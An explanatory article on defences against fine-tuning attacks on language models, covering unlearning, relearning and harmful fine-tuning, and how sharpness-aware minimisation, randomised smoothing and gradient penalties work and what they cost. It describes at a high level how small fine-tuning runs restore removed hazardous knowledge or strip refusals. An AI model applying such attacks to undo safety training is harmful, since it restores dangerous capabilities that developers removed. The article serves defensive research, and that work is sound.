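# Weight averaging, gradient penalties and sharpness-aware training as defences against fine-tuning attacks, and what they cost

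## What is a fine-tuning attack, and why might a smoother model resist it?

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a finished AI model, meant to bring back knowledge or behaviour that the developer removed. A language model trained on much of the internet may be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, recite a copyrighted novel or help with a crime, so its developer trains it not to do these things before release. Someone who can train the model a little further, on a small amount of well-chosen text, can often get the old behaviour back.

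Every fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights, usually only slightly, so a developer might defend against it by looking for weights where small changes have little effect on the model's behaviour. Sharpness-aware minimisation, randomised smoothing, gradient penalties, curvature regularisation and weight averaging are five ways to look for such weights. They differ in how well they withstand attack and in how much computation and memory they add to training.

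### What training does to a model

A language model is a very long formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights, and θ stands for the whole list of them. Most experiments on these defences use models with about seven billion weights. The loss, ℓ(θ), measures how badly the model does on a given collection of text. In ordinary training, it is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that came next.

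Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, g, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and then shifts all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and an epoch is one pass through the data. The slopes change as the weights move, and the Hessian, H, is the table of how fast each slope changes with each weight. It describes the curvature of the loss. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers estimate only the few features of it that they need.

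Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure to a finished model, using far less data than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a model the hospital's report format, and an attacker can use it in the same way to train a model on instructions for a crime.

### Two attacks

Unlearning is training that removes chosen knowledge from a model and leaves the rest alone. The developer assembles a forget set, for instance papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set of unrelated text. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the task as

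minimise over θ: ℓ_f(θ) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the reverse of a normal loss. The retain loss ℓ_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much weight preserving general ability gets relative to forgetting more thoroughly.

The experiments repeatedly use three unlearning methods, which differ mainly in the forget term. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), treats each forget text as a rejected answer and lowers its probability, pushing less once the text has become improbable. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) summarises gradient difference (GradDiff) as raising the ordinary loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. *TULIP* (2026) describes representation misdirection (RMU) as pushing the hidden states, the numbers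 that one layer passes to the next, toward a random direction whenever the input comes from the forget set.

A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set, or on text related to it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. In one example, they asked about influenza and had GPT-4 grade the answer's relevance. The original model scored 8, and the unlearned model, which produced garble, scored 1. After fine-tuning on two public articles, the unlearned model scored 8 again. The training text contained no direct answers to the test questions, so a model that recovers an answer from it probably held that answer all along. Hu and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress knowledge without removing it. Newer methods have the same weakness. *BLADE*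 (2026) reports that a single epoch of fine-tuning on the forget set weakens both its own method and a competitor.

Harmful fine-tuning targets the safety training that teaches a model to refuse malicious requests. Safety training is not meant to remove the knowledge needed to answer those requests, so the attacker only has to remove the refusals. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied a customer who uploads 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful requests with harmful answers. After fine-tuning on these examples, a conventionally safety-trained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 33.7% of malicious prompts, compared with 1.3% when all the uploaded examples were harmless. The paper traced the damage to training steps on harmful data, which lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including answers outside the attacker's data. Steps on a harmless task raised that loss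 slightly.

### Who controls the further training

Both attacks can happen in either of two settings, and success in one is weak evidence about the other.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes. An attacker who downloads them controls every part of any further training, including the data, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The attacker can train all the weights or use LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only small matrices added to them. If an attempt fails, the attacker can try again with different settings. The developer can therefore defend the model only before releasing it.

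In a fine-tuning service, customers upload data, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and customers then use the resulting model without receiving the weights. The provider therefore chooses the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and can add safeguards during or after training. However, Huang and colleagues assume that the provider cannot separate harmful examples from harmless ones. Paying customers also expect the model to learn their task, so researchers report fine-tuning accuracy on that task alongside the safety result.

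In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested one defence in two very different settings, a fine-tuning service and published weights. For the service, they mixed harmful examples into a customer's data, up to a quarter of the total. For published weights, they trained on harmful data alone, with learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and for 5 to 100 epochs.

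### How researchers score the damage

Most of the relearning results come from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wrote questions that are close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it, so the score is a proxy for that knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the biology test has 1,273 questions. Unlearning effectiveness (UE) is one minus the model's accuracy on them, so the defender wants it to be high.

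The useful range of UE is only about 0.35 to 0.75. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy and a UE of 0.75. Zephyr-7B, the usual test model, answers 65.5% correctly before any unlearning, which is a UE of about 0.35. Fan and colleagues motivate their work with an NPO-unlearned Zephyr whose UE fell from 0.74 to 0.39 after relearning from 40 examples, an almost complete reversal of the unlearning. They also report accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, to check that a defence has not damaged the model's general ability.

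*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for removing text from a model when the text's owner wants it removed. Its News set contains BBC articles, and its Books set contains the Harry Potter novels. VerbMem measures how much the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the real one when the model is given the opening. KnowMem scores the model's answers to questions about the text. Both scores should be low on the forget set, while KnowMem should stay high on the retain set.

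The measure for harmful fine-tuning is the harmful score, the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flags as harmful. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of unsafe requests. The score depends on the classifier's threshold, so scores are safe to compare within a paper but rarely across papers. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, counts a prompt as harmful if the highest harm probability exceeds 0.4.

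### What a small change of weights can do

Suppose an attacker moves the weights from θ to θ + δ. If δ is small, a standard approximation, the second-order Taylor expansion, gives the new loss:

ℓ(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

ℓ(θ) is the loss of the model as the developer left it. gᵀδ is the slope for each weight times the change in that weight, summed over all the weights. For a move of a given size, this sum is largest when the attacker moves straight along the gradient and zero when the move is at right angles to it. The last term, ½ δᵀHδ, corrects for how the slope changes during the move.

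The two correction terms grow at different rates. In a toy model with one weight, a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 4, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 through the slope and 0.02 through the curvature. A move of 1 raises it by 0.5 through the slope and 2 through the curvature. So the gradient matters most in a short attack, and curvature matters more as the attack lengthens, until the approximation breaks down.

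One defence is to make the gradient small. An attacker who uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η takes the step δ = −ηg, and the slope term becomes −η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Halving the gradient then cuts the progress of a step to a quarter, because the step is half as long and the slope is half as steep. Part of this advantage is lost with Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choice in these experiments. They rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient, so halving the gradient does not shorten the step and only halves the progress.

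Training can also alter curvature, which affects the two attacks differently, so "smooth" describes at least two designs of defence. An unlearned model sits near a low point of the forget loss, and the attacker wants to climb out. Upward curvature helps the climb, so the defender wants less of it. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker is descending the loss on harmful answers, and upward curvature gets in the way because a long step overshoots. Nguyen and colleagues use this by keeping the gradient small but making the curvature very uneven, strong in some directions and almost absent in others, which can slow gradient descent. They measure the unevenness with the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

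The model's position within the flat region also matters, because the expansion describes only the immediate neighbourhood. A model near the edge can reach a slope with a smaller change to its weights than a model in the middle. The flat region must be one where the model refuses harmful requests, since flatness doesn't help if the model already gives harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues keep the ordinary safety-training loss in their objective for this reason. This seems to work, as their Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 0.67 before any attack, against 0.81 for the conventionally trained one.

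A provider can limit the size of δ through the learning rate and the number of steps. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, so an attacker can keep training until the weights leave the flat region. Nguyen and colleagues say their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. *SAUL* (2026), which smooths the forget loss in the direction most favourable to recovery, similarly warns that robustness to small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

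### Which loss has to be smooth

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so the loss around the same weights can be flat for one dataset and steep for another. The loss on the forget set is the one that matters for resisting relearning. Fan and colleagues plotted the prediction loss around several unlearned models along two random directions in weight space. On the forget set, the surface was sharp around the plain NPO model and visibly flatter around the models with added smoothing. On the retain set, the surfaces hardly differed. Their explanation requires this contrast, but a plot of two directions out of billions can only illustrate it.

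For harmful fine-tuning, the corresponding loss is the one on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. *Antibody* (2026) explains that the attacker's training will push this loss down, so the developer should flatten it beforehand. To do that, the developer needs examples of harmful data and has to hope that the attacker's examples resemble them. *SAUL* also flattens the retain loss, but does so to keep the model's general performance stable when the weights shift.

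Researchers originally developed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and weight averaging to improve generalisation, meaning performance on data not seen in training. The reasoning, according to *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026), was that sharp minima, where the loss climbs quickly under small changes to the weights, tend to generalise worse than flat ones. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) traces part of SAM's motivation to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. SAM itself dates from 2021, and Fan and colleagues credit weight averaging to a 2018 paper. Training a model with SAM in the usual way flattens the ordinary training loss, not the forget loss. Fan and colleagues applied the same techniques to the forget loss, arguing that the worst nearby change of weights, which SAM already searches for, is a fair stand-in for what a relearning attacker would do.

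## How does sharpness-aware minimisation work?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model on the loss at nearby weights chosen to make that loss worse. At each step, the training program moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, SAM cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

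### A contest over the weights

Fan and colleagues extend the unlearning objective with an opponent who may shift the weights by some δ before anyone measures the forget loss:

minimise over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ ℓ_r(θ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ρ is the perturbation radius, the longest shift the opponent may make. The opponent brings the knowledge back by raising the forget loss, so the developer looks for weights at which this loss stays low even after the most damaging permitted shift.

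Foret and colleagues define sharpness as the gap between the highest loss at nearby weights and the loss at the current weights. The highest nearby loss is therefore the current loss plus the sharpness, and minimising it penalises both.

The idea comes from adversarial training, a defence for image classifiers in which the developer finds the small pixel change that most raises the loss, then trains on the altered image. Fan and colleagues perturb weights instead of inputs because a relearning attacker changes weights. They also assume that the attacker's loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed. This is nearly exact for gradient difference, because raising its forget loss amounts to fine-tuning on the forget text. For NPO, raising the forget loss on a single text also raises that text's probability.

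The limit on δ is harder to justify. In adversarial training, a small limit makes sense because a person would notice a large change to an image. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights faces no comparable constraint on how much they change them.

### Finding the worst nearby point

An exact search for the worst δ would mean exploring billions of dimensions at every training step. SAM avoids this by dropping the curvature term from the Taylor expansion:

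ℓ_f(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + gᵀδ

Only gᵀδ depends on the shift. It equals ‖g‖ times ‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points along the gradient and has the full permitted length:

δ = ρ g / ‖g‖

Dividing the gradient g by its norm ‖g‖ gives a vector of length one, and multiplying by ρ extends it to the edge of the permitted region. The shift has length ρ however small the gradient is, so SAM still perturbs the weights by the full distance late in unlearning, when the forget loss has almost levelled off.

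Fan and colleagues start from a copy of the original model and repeat a loop of five steps. They ran the loop 125 times for NPO and gradient difference on the hazardous biology data.

1. Draw an example from the forget set and compute g, the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights θ.
2. Set δ = ρ g / ‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget loss on the same example at θ + δ. Call it g_f.
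4. Draw an example from the retain set and compute its gradient g_r at θ, with no shift.
5. Replace θ by θ − η(g_f + λ g_r), where η is the learning rate.

Step 5 applies the update to θ, so the shift itself does not remain in the weights. Ordinary unlearning would use g in place of g_f, so SAM adds one gradient evaluation per step.

Only the forget loss is computed at the perturbed weights. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used the same split for models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that are not in them. They computed the loss on these invented objects at the perturbed weights, and the losses that protect fluency and correct descriptions at the unperturbed weights.

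The shift can also cover weights that the unlearning method does not train. RMU, for instance, changes only layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model. When Fan and colleagues extended the shift from those layers to layers 1 to 7, the model resisted relearning better. This makes sense because an attacker can train layers that the developer did not change.

### A worked example

For example, the two-weight loss ℓ(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²) describes a long valley with steep walls. Its curvature is 100 across the valley, along x, and 1 down its length, along y. The gradient is (100x, y), so at the point (0.01, 1) it is (1, 1), and an ordinary gradient descent step changes both weights by the same amount.

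With ρ = 0.1, SAM's shift is 0.1 × (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.071, 0.071). At the shifted point, (0.081, 1.071), the gradient is about (8.07, 1.07). SAM's gradient is therefore about eight times that of ordinary training along the steep direction, x, but only about 7% larger along the gentle one, y. The increase in each direction is the curvature times the shift, about 7.07 along x and 0.07 along y.

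With a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step would take x to zero, the floor of the valley. The SAM step takes it to −0.07, on the opposite wall, and later steps keep crossing from side to side. This valley has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM cannot reach a flatter part of it. In a neural network the curvature varies, so training can leave narrow valleys until it reaches one wide enough to settle in.

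### What the shortcut leaves out

The shift ρg/‖g‖ depends on the weights, because g is the gradient at θ. The exact derivative of ℓ_f(θ + ρg/‖g‖) therefore has a further term, which involves second derivatives. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, and Fan and colleagues did the same.

In the valley, the dropped term is about (24.7, −0.2), three times the size of the gradient that SAM keeps, but including it would make the gradient less accurate. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the maximising point, with the shift held fixed. The true worst point within 0.1 of (0.01, 1) is about (0.110, 1.009), where the gradient is (10.96, 1.01). SAM's gradient, (8.07, 1.07), is fairly close to that. Adding the dropped term gives (32.8, 0.8), which is much further away because it is the exact derivative of SAM's approximation to the maximum, not of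 the maximum itself.

A two-weight example is weak evidence about a full network, but Foret and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without the extra term. The two kinds of update pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training, then differed more as the model converged. The model trained without the term had the lower test error. Foret and colleagues called the reason "quite unclear".

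The method is also odd in that it measures a gradient at one point and applies it at another. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) argues that, contrary to the usual account, a gradient from the estimated worst point does not necessarily lower the worst loss around the current weights. A gradient from a point very far away, for example, would be useless. To see why a nearby one helps, Chen and Zhou plotted the loss of an image classifier in the plane containing both gradients. Drawn from the current weights, the gradient from the estimated worst point pointed closer to the highest nearby loss than the current gradient did, so a step in the opposite direction moves the weights more directly away from that high loss.

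The valley behaves this way too. From (0.01, 1), the true worst point lies about 11 units across the valley for each unit along it. The same ratio is 7.5 to 1 for SAM's gradient and 1 to 1 for the ordinary gradient.

In real networks, Chen and Zhou found that SAM's gradient was often an inaccurate guide to the worst point, and that its accuracy varied considerably during training. Taking several uphill steps instead of one does not always help, because the path can curve. In their simulation on a two-dimensional surface, the gradient after several steps was sometimes a less accurate guide than the gradient after one.

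Foret and colleagues had also tried taking several uphill steps. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, the maximum loss found with five steps was about 3% higher than with one, but test error was 2.77% either way. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, several steps gave a slight improvement. A rough estimate of the worst point seems to be enough for generalisation, which is what these experiments measured. A defender cares about the worst point itself, so errors in the estimate could matter more.

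### How far to look

Foret and colleagues found ρ = 0.05 to be a good default for image classifiers. Fan and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 on language models and used 0.01. Because ρ is the length of the whole shift, a ρ of 0.01 spread evenly over seven billion weights changes each weight by only about one ten-millionth.

An attacker can move the weights much further than SAM's radius. The first AdamW step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ changes almost every weight by about 10⁻⁵, so the whole update has a length of roughly 0.8. That is about 80 times SAM's radius, although some of the movement does nothing to restore the lost knowledge. If SAM protects a model against such an attack, the smoothing must extend well beyond that radius, or something else must be helping.

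Increasing the radius ρ has a drawback. Fan and colleagues used NPO to make a model unlearn the Harry Potter books at different values of ρ. They then had it relearn the text and measured how much it could recite (VerbMem).

| Setting | VerbMem on the forget set after relearning (lower is better) | KnowMem on the retain set before relearning (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO without SAM | 67.5 | 34.7 |
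| ρ = 0.001 | 70.9 | 37.4 |
| ρ = 0.01 | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 53.0 | 23.9 |

The smallest radius gave no protection on this measure. With the largest, ρ = 0.1, the model lost knowledge that it should have kept, even though the retain loss never went through the perturbation. Leaving that loss alone therefore does not guarantee that the model's other knowledge survives. Fan and colleagues write that the largest radius disrupts unlearning and stops the model from forgetting effectively, but before the attack this model scored zero on both forget-set measures, like the others, and afterwards it reproduced the least text.

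### Random shifts instead of the worst one

Randomised smoothing (RS) replaces the worst nearby loss with an average:

ℓ_RS(θ) = E[ ℓ_f(θ + δ) ], with each entry of δ drawn from N(0, σ²)

E stands for the average over all possible draws, and N(0, σ²) is the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each weight gets an independent random nudge of typical size σ. No computer can average over all possible nudges, so the training program averages over a few random draws, and Fan and colleagues used three.

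Averaging the loss over random shifts in the weights smooths the loss surface, removing narrow dips and spikes. To second order, the smoothed loss is the original loss plus ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. SAM responds mainly to curvature along the gradient, the direction in which a small step increases the loss most. A random shift in a space of billions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the gradient.

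In the valley, randomised smoothing leaves the average gradient at (1, 1), because a random shift to one side steepens the slope by as much as the opposite shift reduces it. Smoothing changes the average gradient only where the curvature varies. An estimate from three draws is also noisy: with σ = 0.07, the average of three gradients at (0.01, 1) would typically be off by about 4 along x, where the correct value is 1.

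Foret and colleagues compared worst-case shifts with random shifts of a fixed length on CIFAR-10, and the worst-case shifts gave the more accurate classifier. In Fan and colleagues' relearning tests on hazardous biology, randomised smoothing helped but never did better than SAM.

### Scaling the shift to the weights

SAM lets the weights shift by up to the same distance whether they are large or small. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, objected that weight size can be arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by 3 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 3 changes the measured sharpness without changing any output.

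Suppose the loss depends only on the product of two weights and increases with that product. The pairs (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) both have a product of 1. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's shift raises the product to 1.15 from the first pair and to 1.30 from the second, so the same function looks sharper with the second pair.

Adaptive SAM (ASAM) measures each weight's change relative to the weight's own size. As *SAMSON* (2022) sets it out, the limit on the shift becomes ‖δ/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ, where the division is separate for each weight, and the approximate worst shift is

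δ = ρ θ²g / ‖θg‖

with the squaring and multiplication again done weight by weight. Large weights may move further than small ones, and the permitted region becomes an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. In the example, ASAM's shift raises the product to 1.15 from either pair. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to the weight sizes in practice, to keep the calculation stable. They also describe a variant that scales all the weights of an image filter together.

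The rescaling makes sharpness a better predictor of generalisation. Kwon and colleagues trained image classifiers with different settings, then ranked them by sharpness and by generalisation gap, the difference between loss on new data and loss on training data. The rank correlation was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for the adaptive version.

It is less clear whether this is an advantage against fine-tuning attacks. Generalisation depends on the function the network computes, so a good predictor of generalisation should ignore how the weights are scaled, but an attacker's progress depends on the scaling. In the example, the gradient of the product has length 1.4 at (1, 1) and 3.0 at (3, ⅓), so gradient descent starts more than twice as fast from the second pair. ASAM treats the two pairs as equally sharp, while plain SAM does not.

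The change of units also means values of ρ do not carry over between SAM and ASAM. With an ASAM radius of 1, a single weight can change by as much as its own size.

### What SAM does to a forget set

In ordinary training, SAM helps a model learn the pattern that distinguishes one class from another without fitting the accidental details of individual examples. Earlier theoretical work proved this for a simple network. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) shows that this benefit disappears on data the model is meant to forget.

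The proof concerns artificial images made of patches. One patch carries a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise unique to the image. The classifier has two layers of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. A neuron that outputs zero for an input receives no gradient from it, and so learns nothing from it. The unlearning method, NegGrad, lowers the ordinary loss on the retain set with weight α and raises it on the forget set with weight 1 − α.

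SAM always shifts the weights to raise the training loss. For a retained image, this makes the classifier worse at the image by turning down the neurons that respond to its noise. Under Tang and Khanna's assumptions, the shift pushes these neurons below zero, so the update that follows cannot reinforce their memorisation of the noise. For a forget-set image, the sign of the loss is reversed, so raising the training loss makes the classifier better at the image. The shift therefore keeps the same neurons active, and the update acts on them.

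SAM therefore fits the noise in the forget set about as much as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training method. The proven bound on memorised noise from the forget set grows with the logarithm of the patch dimension under both methods. For noise from the retain set, SAM's bound is constant, while SGD's still grows. Tang and Khanna also prove that SAM learns the useful signal faster, so a smaller α is enough to preserve what the model should keep, which leaves more weight for forgetting.

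The assumptions are restrictive. The patches must have far more dimensions than there are images, the signal must be strong enough relative to the noise, and the initial weights and the learning rate must be small. All labels must be correct, the forget set must be smaller than the retain set, and α must be at least the retain set's share of the data. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that they do not model overlap between the two sets, which is common in text.

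Their version of SAM also differs from Fan and colleagues' version for language models. It computes a single weight shift from the combined loss and uses the shifted weights to compute the gradients for both the forget and retain sets, whereas Fan and colleagues compute the retain gradient at the unshifted weights. Fan and colleagues' algorithm therefore lacks the protection against memorising noise in the retain set. The theorems bound the classifier's error after unlearning and have no direct implications for its resistance to further training.

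Tang and Khanna ran a relearning experiment on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained unlearned models on the entire forget set for one epoch and measured how many percentage points of accuracy on that set the models regained. The experiment covered three unlearning methods, three learning rates, and original models trained with either SGD or ASAM, giving 18 comparisons between unlearning with and without ASAM. Models unlearned with ASAM regained less accuracy in 17 of them.

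Some of the differences are very small. With NegGrad on an SGD-trained model, accuracy rose by 8.5 points with ASAM and 8.6 without it at the lowest learning rate. At the highest, ASAM did slightly worse, with a rise of 13.0 points against 12.8. ASAM helped more with random relabelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, reducing the rise from 7.1 points to 6.2 at the lowest rate. The rise is also an imperfect measure, because a model that has forgotten less has less accuracy to regain, and Tang and Khanna note that SAM often leaves higher accuracy on the forget set than SGD does.

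Training the original model with ASAM, before any unlearning, made the later rise larger in 17 of 18 comparisons in the same results. Smoothness from ordinary training evidently did not help these classifiers keep the forget set forgotten.

Tang and Khanna's own method, Sharp MinMax, deliberately increases sharpness in the weights that matter most to the forget set and trains the remaining weights with SAM on the retain set. With ASAM on the retain side, starting from an SGD-trained model, the attacked model regained 8.3 points at the lowest learning rate, slightly less than NegGrad with ASAM. This is evidence that a flat forget loss isn't essential for resisting the attack. Tang and Khanna suggest that the attack's effect stays confined to the sharpened weights, because the method has separated them from the weights that serve the retain set.

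## How do gradient and curvature penalties work?

A gradient penalty (GP) adds the length of the gradient to the training loss, which favours weights where the loss has a gentle slope. Curvature regularisation (CR) adds a measure of how much the gradient changes over a short step. Both are closely related to SAM, whose loss becomes a gradient penalty when the perturbation radius is small.

### From SAM to the gradient penalty

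SAM trains on the loss at θ + ρv, where v = g/‖g‖ is the gradient scaled to length one. The Taylor expansion without its curvature term gives

ℓ(θ + ρv) ≈ ℓ(θ) + ρgᵀv = ℓ(θ) + ρ‖g‖

The last step holds because gᵀg = ‖g‖². Fan and colleagues apply the penalty to the forget loss:

ℓ_GP(θ) = ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

where ∇ℓ_f(θ) is the gradient of the forget loss.

Ordinary gradient descent already weakly penalises large gradients. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, traced this to training moving in separate steps rather than along a continuous path. For plain gradient descent, the built-in penalty is about (η/4)‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss. Fan and colleagues used learning rates of at most 10⁻⁵ on the hazardous biology data, which would make η/4 at most 0.0000025. A developer who wants the effect therefore has to add the penalty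 explicitly, as Barrett and Dherin also did so that they could adjust its strength.

Training on ℓ_GP requires the gradient of ‖g‖. Since ‖g‖ is the square root of gᵀg, the chain rule gives 2Hg / (2‖g‖), which is Hv. The full update direction is therefore g + ρHv.

The Hessian-vector product Hv is the Hessian H multiplied by a list of numbers, v. It measures how fast each entry of the gradient changes as the weights move along v. A program can therefore compute Hv from gradients without building the Hessian.

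In the valley ½(100x² + y²), the gradient at (0.01, 1) is (1, 1), so v is about (0.71, 0.71) and Hv is about (70.7, 0.71). With ρ = 0.1, the penalty adds about (7.07, 0.07) to the gradient, for a total of (8.07, 1.07). This is also SAM's gradient at that point. The two agree on any quadratic loss because the gradient of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so a move of ρv changes it by exactly ρHv.

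The agreement also explains the term that SAM drops from its derivative, about (24.7, −0.2) in this example. On a quadratic, that term is the gradient of ½ρ²vᵀHv, the curvature part of the loss at the shifted point. The gradient penalty omits this part from its loss, so its gradient lacks the same term that SAM drops.

A gradient penalty can favour wide valleys even though it is zero at the bottom of every valley, however narrow. Near the floor, v keeps its full length, so ρHv keeps pushing the weights from wall to wall, as SAM's gradient does. With a learning rate of 0.01, each push is about 0.1 in the example valley, where the curvature across the valley is 100. If that curvature were 1, each push would be about 0.001. In *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) penalise the squared length of the gradient instead. The gradient of their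 penalty is proportional to Hg, so the push weakens as the weights approach the floor.

Fan and colleagues used a much stronger penalty than the derivation suggests. The coefficient that matches SAM to first order would be 0.01, the same as the SAM radius they used, but they searched values between 1 and 10. Their comparison of the two techniques therefore doesn't test how well the approximation works.

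With NPO, training can also lower the penalty without making the attack harder. The NPO gradient for a text is the gradient of the ordinary loss, with its sign reversed, multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. With β = 0.05, the highest value Fan and colleagues tried on the biology data, a text whose log-probability has fallen by 100 has a factor of about 0.013. An attacker who fine-tunes on the ordinary loss follows a gradient about 75 times as long as the one in the penalty. Making the text even less probable would shrink the penalty further but leave the attacker's gradient free to stay large. Gradient difference has no such factor, so its penalty measures the attacker's gradient directly.

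### Where SAM and the penalty differ

A neural network's Hessian changes with its weights. SAM's gradient equals g plus ρ times the average of Hv along the path from θ to θ + ρv. The exact gradient penalty uses Hv only at θ, so it can miss a change in slope further along that path.

Suppose a loss with one weight has a slope of 1 until x = 0.05 and a slope of 3 after that. At x = 0, the curvature is zero, so a gradient penalty with ρ = 0.1 leaves the gradient at 1. SAM uses the gradient at x = 0.1, which is 3. If the slope instead rose evenly from 1 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 0.1, the curvature would be 20, and both methods would give a gradient of 3.

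Networks with ReLU neurons have many such kinks, because a ReLU neuron's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. GELU is a similar function with a smooth bend. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, trained image classifiers with each. Without a penalty, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As ρ rose to 0.1, the gradient penalty made the GELU networks more accurate but the ReLU networks less accurate. SAM worked with both, and the penalty did about as well as SAM on GELU networks.

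Dauphin and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Hessian into two parts. The Gauss-Newton part treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights, so its curvature comes only from how the loss depends on the outputs. The other part, which they call the nonlinear modelling error, comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves and depends on the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, that derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and training software sets it to zero. The penalty therefore still responds to the Gauss-Newton part but omits much of the nonlinear modelling error.

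To test this explanation, they changed only the second derivative that the software used. Adding an artificial smooth bump near zero to ReLU's second derivative raised its accuracy with the penalty almost to GELU's. Setting GELU's second derivative to zero lowered its accuracy to about that of unmodified ReLU. The software still computed outputs and ordinary gradients as before, so this is strong evidence that the missing second derivative caused the failure. In another experiment, they gradually tightened GELU's bend towards a kink, and accuracy fell with the penalty but not in ordinary training.

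Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B use SiLU, which is smooth like GELU, so the penalty should not fail in them for this reason. The nonlinear part of the Hessian may still matter a lot in unlearning. Researchers often ignore it because it vanishes when a model fits its data perfectly, but an unlearned model should predict the forget set badly.

### Exact and approximate computation

Double backpropagation computes the penalty's gradient exactly. The software first computes g, then treats ‖g‖ as the output of a longer calculation and differentiates that calculation as well. The alternative is a finite difference, which compares the gradients at two nearby points:

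Hv ≈ [∇ℓ(θ + rv) − ∇ℓ(θ)] / r

This method needs only ordinary gradients, and Karakida and colleagues found that it was faster than double backpropagation. It computes the average of Hv over the distance r, which is slightly different from what double backpropagation computes.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, write the resulting update direction for a penalty of strength λ as

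(1 − λ/r) ∇ℓ(θ) + (λ/r) ∇ℓ(θ + rv)

When λ = r, the first term disappears and only SAM's gradient is left. SAM is therefore a gradient penalty computed by a finite difference whose step size equals the penalty strength. When Dauphin and colleagues contrast SAM with the penalty, they are in these terms contrasting a long finite-difference step with an exact derivative.

In theory, a very short step comes close to the exact derivative, but it also makes the two gradients almost identical. Subtracting them then removes most of their accurate digits and leaves mainly rounding error. Karakida and colleagues saw this instability in their experiments.

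They also compared double backpropagation with finite differences that stepped either uphill or downhill, using a small fully connected network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fairly long uphill steps gave the highest accuracy on new images, and the best settings were close to those that correspond to SAM.

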